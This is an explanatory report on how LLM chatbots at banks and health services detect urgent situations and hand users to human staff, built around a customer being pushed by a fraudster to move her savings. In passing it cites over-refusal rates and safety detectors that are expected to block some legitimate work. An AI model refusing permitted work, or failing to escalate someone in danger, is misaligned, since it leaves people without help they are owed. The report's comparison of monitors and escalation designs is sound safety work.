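# Detecting urgency and handing over to people when language models handle regulated conversations

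## What urgency, regulated conversations and handoff mean

Banks, insurers, health services and public agencies increasingly use chatbots to answer the people they serve. Most of the newer chatbots use a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to write a suitable reply to almost anything. Many of these conversations are regulated, meaning that the organisation has legal or professional duties to the person, whether an employee or a program replies. A few of these regulated conversations involve an emergency, which the person may not mention or even recognise.

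A bank customer opens the chat in her banking app and asks how to raise her payment limit. She says she is in a hurry because "the fraud team" is on the other line and wants her to move her savings. Her question has a one-line answer, but she needs a member of staff within minutes. Whether she gets one depends on the model and on what the bank has set up around it.

### The parts of a deployed chatbot

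The developer is the company that trains a model, and the deployer is the organisation that offers it to customers or patients, here the bank. The model is usually a general one that can also draft a letter or correct computer code. The deployer makes it into a bank's chatbot with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation. Instruction-following is the model's general ability to do what written instructions say, without any component made for the task.

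*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) includes the full system prompt for Rho-Bank, a fictional bank built to test models on customer service. Rho-Bank's chatbot starts with 14 tools (functions in the bank's software that it can call) and can unlock 51 more by finding them described in a library of 698 internal documents. One tool transfers the conversation to a human agent. The chatbot may use it when it can do nothing else for the customer, and only after asking. If the chatbot could help but the customer wants a person anyway, it must first offer its own help, and it may transfer once the customer has asked four times. Documents in the library can override these rules for particular scenarios. None of the prompt's seven general guidelines mentions urgency. A model that followed them exactly could therefore keep the bank customer in the chat, since it can raise a payment limit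 itself, unless it happened to look up a document that covered her case. Because Rho-Bank is fictional, its prompt is weak evidence of what real banks write, but it shows how a sensible-looking prompt can make a transfer depend on what the chatbot can do and not on the danger the customer is in.

Tools also let a chatbot do harm directly. *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) extends the same fictional bank into a test of fraud. Its 17 tools include temporary limit increases, account transfers, card freezes and escalation to a human, so a single tool call can help either the fraudster or the customer.

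Some deployers add a monitor, a separate program or model that reads the conversation and raises an alarm. There may or may not be staff to take over. Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2025), in *Customer Service Operations*, describe the chatbot as a gatekeeper that can take on a virtually unlimited number of enquiries and passes those it cannot resolve to scarcer and costlier people, who may keep limited hours. Staff can also be unavailable when one human service hands over to another. In a Washington State pilot, operators on the emergency number 911 passed suitable callers to 988, the American suicide and crisis line. According to the Washington State Department of Health's *Mental Health Crisis Call Diversion Initiative* (2025), two of the three partnerships did not run round the clock during the pilot, though they do now, and one 911 operator described having to find another way to handle a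 call when nobody at 988 picked up.

Software developers use "handoff" to mean passing control from one AI agent to another, as in OpenAI's guide *Orchestration and handoffs*. OpenAI's *Handoffs* gives the example of a tool called transfer_to_refund_agent. A customer could go through several of these handoffs without reaching a person, but someone in danger needs a handoff to a member of staff.

### A routine question in an urgent situation

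The customer has encountered a well-known fraud. Monzo's *My bank says I need to move my money* (2019), a British bank's warning to its customers, describes how it works. A caller claims to be from the bank, reports a serious security problem, gives the victim the details of a "safe account", and presses her to transfer everything at once. The industry calls this "authorised" push payment fraud because the victim makes the payment herself. According to the warning, more than 35,000 people in the United Kingdom lost a total of £145 million to it in the first half of 2018.

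NatWest International's *Impersonation fraud* says that neither a bank nor the police will ever ask a customer to transfer money to a safe account, and Bank of Scotland's *Scam calls* treats any caller who wants you to move your money as a fraudster. Her aside therefore almost certainly describes a fraud. Whoever answers her can recognise it without rare expertise, but must connect a half-sentence about a phone call to a rule about fraud while answering a question about something else.

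The situation is urgent because she has lost nothing yet, but her savings may be gone a few minutes after she sends the money. A higher limit would let her lose more of them.

It is also a regulated conversation, because her bank has legal duties as a payment provider that a friend receiving the same texts would not have. These duties vary by country. In the United Kingdom they include following a regulator's policy on reimbursing victims of payment scams, which Pai and Xian used as one reference for their categories of fraud. The bank cannot meet its duties with an identity check, which she would pass because she is who she says she is. It has to ask whether she should be making this payment at all.

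Pai and Xian wrote nine test cases of this type, in which the chatbot must protect a verified customer whom a fraudster has manipulated into authorising a payment. A second language model played the customer. Typically the chatbot had to recognise the warning sign, not just stall, and any escalation had to give the correct reason, because a wrong one can mislead the person who receives it. The four models tested handled two, three, four and five of the nine cases. Each model ran each case only once, a language model graded the transcripts, and the four were open-weight or lower-cost models rather than the strongest on the market. The results show that a competent model can fail a case any fraud officer would call obvious, but they don't estimate how often a bank's chatbot would fail.

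### Urgency and its lookalikes

Emergency departments need a clear definition of urgency because their nurses must decide which patients to treat first. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care (2024), in its triage training kit, defines urgency by how soon someone must see a patient to keep the patient from getting worse or suffering further. More generally, urgency is the degree to which delay adds to the harm a person will suffer. Triage scales express it as a maximum wait. The Australasian scale has five categories, with limits of 0, 10, 30, 60 and 120 minutes. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026) describes the Hong Kong scale, which has the same limits for the three most urgent categories but allows 120 and 180 minutes for the other two.

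Under the Australian kit, nurses should also choose the category based on the most urgent feature of a case. If the bank applied this rule, the phone call would determine the urgency of the conversation, even if most of the chat was about the limit.

Strong emotion is the signal most likely to be mistaken for urgency, but it is a poor guide. In *Is dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation affected by a bystander's emotional stress state*, Tuffley, Folke and colleagues (2023) asked trained listeners to rate 655 cardiac arrest calls from the Copenhagen region. Only 211 callers (32.2%) sounded emotionally stressed. Many of the calm callers were health professionals, but half of the 361 callers who were relatives of the patient were calm too. The sample excluded arrests that the dispatcher had failed to recognise, so it cannot show whether calm callers are missed more often. Emotion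 does carry some information. The review *Features of Emergency Medical System calls* cites one study in which call-takers recognised cardiac arrest most often when the caller was most distraught, and another in which a calm caller falsely reassured them. A system that relied on distress to detect urgency would catch some emergencies, but it would also react to people who are furious about a fee and miss many emergencies like that of the bank customer, who sounds busy and perhaps grateful that somebody is looking after her money.

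Difficulty is also separate from urgency. In one of Shi and colleagues' tasks, a customer wants to close two accounts and open two others in an order that the bank's rules make impossible. The chatbot has to piece the conflict together from separate documents, explain it, and carry out twelve steps in the right sequence. The best combination of model and search method in their early 2026 experiments completed about a quarter of their tasks on a single attempt. Yet this customer can wait until Monday without harm. A chatbot that calls for help only when a task is too hard for it will pass him to a person, but not the woman dealing with the fraudster.

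An explicit request for a person is the easiest signal to detect, and Rho-Bank's prompt even requires counting such requests. But many people who ask for a human are in no hurry. The bank customer does not ask, because she believes she is already talking to bank staff. Others in danger refuse to be transferred; eight of the 45 staff in the Washington pilot who described further difficulties mentioned such callers. A request for a person is therefore weak evidence of how long someone can wait, though there may be good reasons, some of them legal, to honour every one.

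### Referral, cold transfer and warm transfer

Escalation is the decision that a person should be involved, and handoff is the transfer of the conversation to a member of staff. Either can happen without the other. A chatbot may escalate at two in the morning when nobody is on duty, or it may hand over a customer because she has asked four times for a person, without judging whether her case needs one. A referral is weaker than a handoff because it tells the user whom to contact but doesn't transfer the conversation.

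Telling the bank customer to contact the fraud team would be almost useless, because she believes she is already speaking to them. A better referral would tell her that the person on the phone is a criminal and that she should hang up and ring the number on her card. Even that would work only if she ended a call with someone who has frightened her and is telling her what to do. NENA's *Standard for 9-1-1/988 Interactions* (2025), from the American association for emergency call centres, advises 911 and 988 services not to disconnect when it is unclear that the caller will go on to seek more suitable help. By that test, a referral alone is not enough for the bank customer, because it is unclear that she would hang up and ring her bank.

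A cold transfer only connects the line. She would join a queue, and whoever answered would know nothing of what she had written. If they asked how the bank could help, she would naturally ask about her payment limit again, and the phone call might not come up. NENA strongly recommends against such transfers.

A warm transfer passes on the context and introduces the person. In the Washington pilot, which transferred 4,784 calls in eleven months, the 911 operator first offered the caller a connection to 988. If the caller agreed, the operator rang the crisis line with the caller still on the phone, gave the counsellor the caller's name, the nature of the crisis and any steps already taken, and transferred the call. NENA requires the caller's consent and says the operator should also share a callback number and an incident number.

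In the bank's case, the chatbot might leave the limit unchanged, tell the customer that the call looks like a fraud and that it is bringing in a colleague, and stay with her until the colleague answers. The colleague would read that a caller posing as the fraud team has told the customer to move her savings, that the caller is still on the line, and that no payment has gone out. The colleague could then begin with the fraud instead of the limit.

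The drawback of warm transfers is mostly the time they take. Dada and colleagues found in a survey that customers prefer them even when they mean a longer wait, but the survey measured attitudes to ordinary customer service. For this customer, the harm happens during the wait, so a warm transfer at the end of a long queue could help her less than one blunt sentence at the start. Dada and colleagues also treat every transfer from a chatbot as cold, because chatbots typically cannot make warm ones. A language model can now write the summary in seconds, but it is harder to have somebody there to read it. A protocol also does not guarantee that a transfer will be warm. Of the 26 crisis counsellors in Washington who reported further difficulties, nine described callers who were confused about why they had been transferred. One counsellor wrote that many callers did not know they were being put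 through to a crisis line and were upset not to be speaking to the police.

### Under-triage and over-triage

Triage is the sorting of people by urgency. Under-triage rates a case as less urgent than it is, and over-triage rates it as more urgent. According to the Australian kit, under-triage endangers the patient, while over-triage endangers the others who are waiting. *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* (Nguyen, Meczner and colleagues, 2022) adds that over-triage can also hurt the patient through unnecessary tests and treatments. A bank that treats the customer's message as a question about limits has under-triaged her. If it sends everyone who asks about limits to the fraud desk, it over-triages nearly all of them, and she has to wait behind them.

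Over-triage can fall sharply while under-triage barely changes. Wong and Wong gave a language model 236 sets of real triage notes from a Hong Kong emergency department and sorted its answers into three bands of urgency. With a prompt alone, the model placed 68 patients too high and four too low. When it could also consult the local guidelines and similar past cases, it placed 30 too high and three too low. Nurses had already drawn out and recorded the symptoms in those notes, which a chatbot used by the public would have to do itself. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* found no agreed standard for how much of either error is tolerable in remote symptom advice, and set its own limits in advance of under 5% for under-triage of urgent cases and under 30% for over-triage.

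### Three views and four questions

There are three broad views about what would protect the bank customer. The first is that a capable model with good instructions is enough, because it already knows about this kind of fraud and a few lines in the system prompt can tell it what to do. The second is that detection and handoff must be built and tested as separate parts, because a general model may miss an aside while it answers another question, which would put her savings at risk. The third is that people need a guaranteed route to a human, whatever the software concludes about them. A bank could act on all three, but they differ on where its money and effort should go, and they disagree on four questions of fact and judgement. Do models recognise urgency that the person has not named? Do they act on it once they have recognised it? Where should the escalation threshold (the confidence level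 below which a system passes the decision to a person) be set when urgent conversations are a small share of the whole? And what does a human takeover achieve for the person on the other end?

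## The view that a capable model with good instructions is enough

On this view, a strong general model can protect the customer who is on the phone with a fraudster, provided the bank gives it a system prompt that describes what counts as urgent and a tool that transfers the chat to staff. The model judges urgency itself, so the bank doesn't need a separate system to detect it. A prompt like Rho-Bank's probably wouldn't protect her, but the bank could fix that in an afternoon by rewriting a paragraph.

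### A sample instruction and what the model does with it

A bank might add this to its system prompt:

> Before you act on a request, consider whether delay could harm this customer's finances, health or safety. Signs include someone telling them to move money, a payment they do not recognise, or talk of self-harm. Anger or hurry alone does not count. If you see a sign, do not change limits or send payments. Tell the customer what worries you and call transfer_to_human with a two-sentence summary, without waiting for them to ask.

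When the customer sends her message, the bank's software gives the model one long text containing the instructions, a description of each tool and the conversation so far. The model replies with words for the customer, a tool call, or both.

If all goes well, the model connects her aside about the fraud team with the first sign on the list. The instruction doesn't cover safe accounts or impersonation, so the model has to draw on its training for the fact that banks never ask customers to move money to a safe account. It leaves the limit unchanged, warns her that the caller is probably a criminal, and calls the transfer tool. In its summary, it writes that a caller posing as the fraud team wants her to move her savings, and that no payment has gone out. The bank's software runs the tool call and returns a result, perhaps a wait of three minutes or a notice that the desk is closed. The model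 uses that result in its next message. If the desk is closed, it can ask her to hang up and ring the number on her card.

One model does all of this while also handling the question about the limit. The warning, the refusal and the summary should agree because they come from a single reading of the conversation. But if the model misses the aside, nothing else in the system will catch it. The model also runs only when the software sends it something, so it will not detect that a frightened customer has stopped typing.

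### Urgency that only context reveals

The main argument for leaving the judgement to a general model is that urgency often depends on how the things a person has said relate to each other. A keyword list containing "fraud" would catch the bank customer only because she happened to use that word. It would miss her if she had written that a nice man from the bank was helping her over the phone, and it would also catch everyone who disputes a card charge or asks when the fraud desk opens. A general model can tell these messages apart because it has learned what they mean.

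The developers describe the problem in much the same way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September 2026, describes tests on self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the danger, though the whole conversation can. It reports significant gains on all of these tests. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that new training and policies improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% where the danger was to someone else. These are relative gains, so a rise from 40% to 60% and one from 60% to 90% would both count as 50%. The gains still support the claim that developers can teach a model to use earlier messages to interpret later ones.

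### What developers train, and the results they report

A bank that relies on the model also benefits from safety work the developer has already done. For an October 2025 update, OpenAI drew on more than 170 clinicians, who wrote ideal replies and rated the model's own. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the updated GPT-5 complied with the company's policy in 91% of more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, against 77% for the version released that August. On other mental health conversations, such as those with signs of psychosis or mania, compliance rose from 27% to 92%. Clinicians who compared replies found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o. But the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so a score above 90% means that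 the model closely followed OpenAI's written policy, which some clinicians would dispute in particular cases.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published comparable figures in December 2025. When a single message showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, its three newest models responded appropriately between 98.6% and 99.3% of the time. They refused harmless requests on the subject in at most 0.075% of cases. Results were worse in longer conversations, where Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 in 78%, and the older Opus 4.1 in 56%. The longer conversations are the better guide for a bank, since its customers rarely open with a plain statement of danger.

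Anthropic ran these tests without a system prompt, and OpenAI runs many of its own without the extra safeguards that surround ChatGPT. That makes the figures more useful here, because a bank that builds on one of these models starts from roughly what the developers tested. But an appropriate reply in these tests usually means a supportive answer that refers the user to a helpline, whereas the bank needs a transfer to its own staff. The tests also concentrate on mental health, so for payment fraud the bank would depend on the model's general knowledge. The cheaper models in Pai and Xian's test often failed to protect the manipulated customer.

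Progress from one release to the next is also uneven. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on the versions released in August, includes long simulated conversations in which another program plays a difficult user and a grader checks every reply. On self-harm, 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies complied with policy, down from 96.7% for the model it replaced. On other mental health topics, the figure was 98.1%. OpenAI saw no matching rise in bad replies during its live experiments, and GPT-6 Astra improved on Sol a month later. Anthropic's June report on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 also noted some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm. A bank that upgrades its model without changing the prompt may therefore handle emergencies worse, and it would have to run its own tests to find out.

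### Emergency referral in HealthBench

The largest public test of health conversations is OpenAI's HealthBench. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop its 5,000 conversations, which fall into seven themes. Physicians wrote a marking scheme for each conversation, and a language model, GPT-4.1, grades responses against it. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that this grader agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other.

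GPT-6 Astra scores 58.3 out of 100 on the full test and 36.6 on a harder selection. On HealthBench Consensus, which uses only criteria that several physicians endorsed, it scores 95.5, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI believes the full test is near the point where differences between leading models are mostly noise. These scores combine criteria ranging from tone to completeness, so a model could score well overall and still handle emergencies badly.

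One of the seven themes is emergency referral. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 453 conversations from this theme. Physicians had sorted the conversations into three groups: emergencies, cases that might be emergencies depending on a missing fact, and non-emergencies. The models were asked to assign each conversation to one of these groups. Four were general models, and the fifth, Jev, is a specialised model that only returns probabilities for a list of options.

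| Model | Emergencies recognised (of 139) | Uncertain cases sent straight to emergency care (of 180) | Non-emergencies sent to emergency care (of 134) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 137 | 30 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 135 | 63 | 6 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 134 | 42 | 0 |
| Jev | 133 | 21 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 131 | 27 | 1 |

This is good evidence for the view. The strongest general model missed two of 139 emergencies, while the specialised model missed six. The models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, which probably lowered their scores. Google's entry scored 94.2%, but it was a small model from 2025, so its score is little guide to how well Google's best model would do.

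But the test was easier than a bank's or a clinic's chat in one important way, because You and colleagues told each model to choose an emergency referral, defined the options, and asked for nothing else. A bank's chatbot has another job and must check for danger without being told to. Researchers also disagree about how much the format of such tests affects the results (see the section on medical emergencies).

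In a test closer to ordinary use, OpenAI asked physicians to write answers to representative health conversations. They had unlimited time and could use the internet but not AI. Other physicians compared their answers with those from several models, reviewing 3,500 responses in all. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default for free users, missed warning signs or a needed referral less often than the physicians did. The test covered only written answers, whereas a doctor on the telephone can also hear that a caller is short of breath.

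### Changing and checking a written policy

A policy written in plain language is easy to check and change. A compliance officer can read the sample instruction, object to a sentence and have it replaced the same day, whereas changing a trained detector means collecting examples and retraining it. In its own app, Anthropic largely dealt with the June regressions by updating the system prompt. In July, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with safety instructions in the prompt than with no prompt at all, in both single messages and longer conversations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports the same effect in September.

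The most detailed figures come from a related problem. OpenAI placed its models in simulated workplaces, with tools such as email and sales software, and counted harmful outcomes such as unauthorised purchases. It then added a written policy on when to stop and ask the user for approval. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of harmful outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0%, and its rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. GPT-6 Astra's overall rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, because it was already low.

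So a page of instructions can make a capable model stop before it acts, which is much of what the bank wants. But OpenAI had trained Astra to follow this kind of policy, and a bank's own rules may work less well. A rule that the model must ask the user first would also not protect the bank customer, who would approve the transfer because the fraudster has told her to.

Instructions are easy to edit, but even a small edit can change a model's answers. When You and colleagues reworded a yes-or-no question about whether a patient had given enough information, Jev changed its answer in 15 to 17 of 135 cases, depending on the answer format. Jev is not a chatbot, but the result suggests that small edits shouldn't be assumed harmless. An auditor who has approved the text still needs to check how the model responds to it. The section on thresholds discusses whether wording can reliably move the point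 at which a model escalates.

### Testing whether a model follows the rules

Rho-Bank descends from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). In that test, a language model plays a customer with a goal, and the chatbot has a written policy and a set of tools, including one for transferring the customer to a human. *MUA-RL* (2025), which used the test to train and compare chatbots, reports 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, each written so that the policy allows only one correct outcome. When the conversation ends, a program compares the company's database with the state it should be in.

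Yao and colleagues also measured consistency with a score called pass^k, which is the chance that a model succeeds at the same task in all of k attempts. A model that succeeds 95% of the time on every task would pass eight attempts in a row only about 66% of the time (0.95^8 ≈ 0.66). In 2024, GPT-4o completed fewer than half the tasks on a single attempt and passed all eight attempts on fewer than a quarter of the retail tasks. Those results are now out of date. The low scores on τ-Knowledge, the much harder banking version, are more recent, but much of the difficulty there was in finding the right documents.

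A later version, τ²-bench, adds a telecoms company whose customers must carry out some steps themselves. *TabAgent* (2026) found that failures in its recorded conversations came mostly from wrong details in tool calls and mishandled policy steps, and less often from picking the wrong tool. If this carries over to banking, the model will probably pick the right tool for fetching a human, and the bank should worry more about whether the model follows the rule for using that tool.

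None of these scores measures how well a chatbot handles urgency. The customers want refunds and new flights, and the final check is of the database. A correct transfer and a polite refusal to help often both leave the database unchanged, so this check alone cannot distinguish a customer who reached a person from one who gave up.

Phase-level evaluation instead assesses the course of the conversation. *All Required, In Order* (Kulkarni, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2026) divides a conversation into phases, such as confirming identity or asking about dangerous symptoms. For each phase, an evaluator records the turn where it starts, the turn where it is first properly complete, and whether it passes. The conversation must then satisfy two rules. Coverage means that every required phase passes, and OrderSafe means that no safety-critical phase starts before the phases it depends on have finished.

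In one example, an AI agent called an insurer to check a patient's cover. The agent completed every required phase, but the call failed because it began asking about cover at turn 42 and didn't finish confirming the patient's identity until turn 52. A check for completeness alone would have passed the call. In a second example, a medical interview about a cough, the doctor must ask about warning signs such as coughing blood before proposing tests.

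The bank could use the same method to test its prompt. It would require the chatbot to find out who wants the payment made before changing the limit, so a chat that raised the limit and then warned the customer would fail. Kulkarni and colleagues illustrate the method with these two conversations but do not score any models. The bank would require the fraud question only in some conversations, and a person or a system would still have the hard task of recognising from half a sentence that this is one of them.

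### The case against extra detectors

Supporters of the view can also argue that a separate monitor would do harm. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI points out that when a condition is rare, even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. It estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages, or 500 in a million, contain signs of suicidal thinking. A monitor that caught 99% of those and correctly ignored 99% of the rest would find 495 of the 500 and raise 9,995 false alarms, about twenty for every correct one. Anthropic accepts a similar drawback in cybersecurity, where it uses separate detectors to stop Claude Fable 5.1 from assisting with attacks and expects them to keep blocking some legitimate work.

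Two systems can also give conflicting instructions. The bank customer might see a message from the model to stay in the chat for a colleague and a banner from a monitor to ring the fraud line, while the man on the phone is giving her instructions of his own.

The arithmetic also applies to a model's own judgement, so a general model that wrongly escalated 1% of ordinary chats would overwhelm the staff in the same way. Its advantage over a silent monitor is that it can ask a question before it escalates. Asking "Did they call you, or did you call them?" would settle the bank customer's case with almost no inconvenience to anyone else.

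Models often seem not to ask for more information when they should. CARE-Bench, a second test by You et al., reveals a patient's case in stages and asks the model at each stage whether to recommend a level of care or seek more information first. GPT-5.6 Sol chose urgent care at all 26 points where that was right. Of the 37 points where it should have asked for more information, it did so at 10, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so at none. When the researchers asked Jev only whether it had enough information, it correctly flagged 36 of the 37 points as needing more, but it also wrongly flagged 54 of the other 98. A bank could write "if in doubt, ask" into its prompt, but it would have to check that the model asks the right customers.

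### Who holds the view

Designs that rely on the model and its prompt alone are easier to find than explicit claims that these are enough. The fictional Rho-Bank uses such a design. The two developers whose results most strongly support the view both hold a weaker version of it.

OpenAI relies first on the model itself and adds other safeguards. It calls training the "primary lever" for a related problem, models that misbehave, and describes monitoring as additional protection. For people in distress, it sends some sensitive conversations to safer models and uses a separate model to write short safety notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. Anthropic describes its approach to suicide and self-harm as "multi-layered" in its published protocol. A small separate model scans conversations on Claude.ai and triggers a banner with helplines when it detects a risk.

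Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, doubts that even this is enough for teenagers. Its review found that Claude provides crisis resources when users signal self-harm, but concluded that a general assistant cannot reliably judge when to inform, listen or refer someone elsewhere. The review assessed emotional support for teenagers, which is a more delicate task than spotting bank fraud, but a health service or a school would face the same difficulty.

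Anthropic's banner is a feature of its own app, so a bank that builds a chatbot on Claude gets the trained model without the banner and has to decide whether to add a detector.

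## The view that detection and handoff must be built as separate parts

On this view, the bank should add the detector. The main model keeps answering the question about the payment limit, while a second component reads the same conversation and decides only whether a person should step in. A third component may carry out the handoff.

Supporters mainly argue that a model can't reliably judge whether it should answer a question while it is answering it. They add that a bank can test, tune and replace a separate part without disturbing the rest of the chatbot. The bank can also tell a regulator how often that part fails, whereas a paragraph in a system prompt has no error rate of its own because its effect depends on the model, the task and the rest of the prompt.

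*Polaris* (2024) made an early practical case for separate parts. It describes a health care voice agent whose main model is double-checked by specialist models, and developers can update, repair or replace one specialist while the others keep running. This separation would help a bank if the developer of its main model released a new one that handled self-harm worse than its predecessor, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol, because at least the detector would stay the same. According to *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025), the detector must also be built for the purpose. General safety filters look for content such as sexual material and violence, while the signs of a psychiatric crisis are often subtler.

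### What a narrow task does to a capable model

The central argument has experimental support from radiology. For *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) wrote 64 descriptions of chest scans. Each included a nodule (a small spot on the lung) and a dangerous finding that Shin's prompts did not mention, such as trapped air compressing the lung. When Shin asked four models to report everything clinically significant, their answers included the dangerous finding almost every time. When Shin asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, Claude Haiku 4.5 included the dangerous finding in 53% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48%, GPT-4o mini in 9% and GPT-4o in 8%. The models still completed the nodule work-up in 91% of cases.

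Shin then had a second model check the first one's reports. GPT-4o mini wrote nodule reports on 24 of the cases and left out the dangerous finding in all of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received each report with the original description and an instruction to flag any critical finding that the report had omitted. It caught all 24 omissions and raised three false alerts on 24 matched cases with no dangerous finding. Sonnet had itself left out about half of the dangerous findings when its task was to report on the nodule, so the change of task probably mattered more than the change of model.

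Answer length also seems to matter. Answers to a single narrow question averaged 189 characters, compared with 1,770 for the open request, and almost never mentioned the dangerous finding. As Shin added more questions about the nodule, the answers got longer and Haiku began to mention the danger again, but the OpenAI models did not. The models did worst when giving short answers to single questions, which is how customer service chatbots usually respond.

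The effect varies by model. GPT-5 left out the dangerous finding in every usable answer, though only nine usable pairs remained for the detailed work-up, and Gemini 2.5 Pro left it out nearly every time. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83% to 96% of cases, and still did so in 96% when the prompt forbade any other finding and counted a mention as a failure. Developers can evidently train a model to mention such findings, so the argument about busy models applies to many models but does not establish a permanent limit.

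The comparison was also between a narrow instruction and an open one. A bank would combine the two by giving the model a narrow task and telling it to watch for danger throughout, as in the sample instruction above. Shin's results are therefore strong evidence against prompts like Rho-Bank's, which never mention urgency, but weaker evidence against prompts that do.

### A safety layer switched on and off

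Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, tested whether a separate safety layer changes how a chatbot responds to someone at risk. Most of them work for Sword Health, a digital health company. In their design, a small classifier (a model that only assigns labels) reads each new message along with the conversation so far and labels it safe, self-harm or harm to others. They tuned it to miss as few cases of risk as possible. A general model, GPT-5-chat, then checks each alarm against a written policy and dismisses those triggered by figures of speech or by accounts of past events with no sign of present risk. If it upholds the alarm, the software adds a protocol to the chatbot's instructions. Under this protocol, the chatbot should acknowledge what the person has said and respond to the risk, or ask a clarifying question first if the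 signs are ambiguous.

A language model played 200 patients whose stories came from real accounts of mental health problems. Each conversation ran normally until the first confirmed alarm and then split into two versions, one with the protocol and one without. Five licensed psychologists rated the results without knowing that they were comparing two systems. With the protocol, the estimated share of proper responses to risk rose from 62.9% to 88.5% for GPT-5-chat and from 28.3% to 87.5% for the open model Qwen3.5-27B. The gain for GPT-5-chat is uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 50 percentage points. A "proper" response meant suitable questions and crisis resources in the chat, so the study did not measure transfers to staff.

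This is the most direct evidence for the view, but it doesn't separate the effect of the detector from that of the instructions. With the layer off, the chatbots had no detector and no added instructions about escalation. Putting the layer's page of instructions in the system prompt from the start might have achieved part of the gain. Areias and colleagues doubt that prompting is enough, and cite an earlier study in which more than a third of responses remained inappropriate despite a system prompt on suicide risk. Testing the detector against a well-written permanent prompt on the same conversations would be stronger evidence than either result.

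The layer was also often late. Of 264 conversations with real risk, its first alarm came on the same turn as the first psychologist's in 146 and earlier in five. It came one turn later in 37 and two or more turns later in 55, and it never came in the other 21. The psychologists often disagreed with each other about the exact turn. A short delay may matter little in a long talk about despair, but in the bank's chat, the model could raise the payment limit during a two-turn delay.

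### A second model that watches for handoff conditions

The simplest way to build a separate detector is to give a second general model its own prompt. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes how NatWest, a British bank, did this in an agent that sorts reports of fraud, scams and disputed payments. The main model asks the customer questions and then classifies the case as fraud, scam, dispute or inconclusive. Its prompt sets out its role, how it should behave, the order of its questions and what it must not do. A second model checks for reasons to end the automated chat, such as signs that the customer is vulnerable or wants to stop. It then guides the customer to a better route, such as a direct phone line to a specialist team. If the customer has to dial the number, this is a referral rather than a handoff.

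The bank tested the sorting on about 3,000 simulated cases, in which language models played customers based on transcripts of real phone calls. Accuracy was 20.0% to 30.6% better than the bank's old phone menu's, depending on the model. The bank tested the handoff model separately, with scripted trigger phrases. Precision and recall were both above 90% in all the key handoff scenarios, so fewer than one alarm in ten was wrong and the model missed fewer than one in ten of the cases that needed a handoff.

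A bank could show those two numbers to a regulator, which is the benefit that supporters of this view promise. But NatWest's own researchers ran the tests, and they used scripted phrases, which measure whether the model reacts to signals that somebody anticipated. It is harder to script tests for customers who are vulnerable in unexpected ways or who mention their vulnerability in passing.

Tests of how the agent treats distressed people are also hard to automate. The bank's experts and GPT-4.1 both gave the conversations yes-or-no ratings. They agreed 79% to 92% of the time on matters such as compliance and factual accuracy, but only about 60% of the time on empathy and frustration, compared with 50% for random ratings. Atreya and colleagues conclude that emotionally delicate cases may need human checks once the agent is in use.

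The bank customer would never reach this agent, because she isn't reporting a fraud. The second model would protect her only if the bank ran it on its ordinary chat, where false alarms would be a bigger problem (see the section on thresholds).

### A small trained classifier

Intercom, which sells customer service software, replaced a general model in its chatbot Fin with a small classifier because the general model took time to read each conversation and cost money on every turn. Yarullin (2025) describes how the company made this change in *To escalate, or not to escalate, that is the question*. After each message, the system chooses between continuing the chat, offering to hand over to a person, and escalating at once. It bases the choice on the conversation and on guidelines that each business writes, such as an instruction to escalate when a customer is angry about billing.

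| Version | Escalation accuracy | Why Intercom moved on |
|---|---|---|
| General model with a prompt | – | Slow, with little control over thresholds |
| Small language models trained on 100,000 examples | 97% | Another type of model promised to be faster and more predictable |
| Classifier without guidelines, English only | 98% | Could not apply the guidelines, which 75% of conversations now had |
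| Classifier with guidelines, trained on 4 million examples | 97.4% | Now in use |

None of the earlier versions failed outright. The second classifier scored slightly lower than the first because it had a harder job, and it produces three results at once. It reads the conversation and the guidelines together and turns every word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. One small calculation on those numbers gives the probabilities of the three outcomes, and another picks one of eight reasons. For each guideline, the system averages the numbers of its words into a single list *h* and computes

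P(guideline applies) = σ(*Wh* + *b*),

where training sets *W* and *b*, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises the sum of the errors on all three results, so what the model learns about reasons and guidelines can also improve the decision to escalate. Because the output is a probability, Intercom can move the threshold directly, and Yarullin reports that doing so reduced missed escalations.

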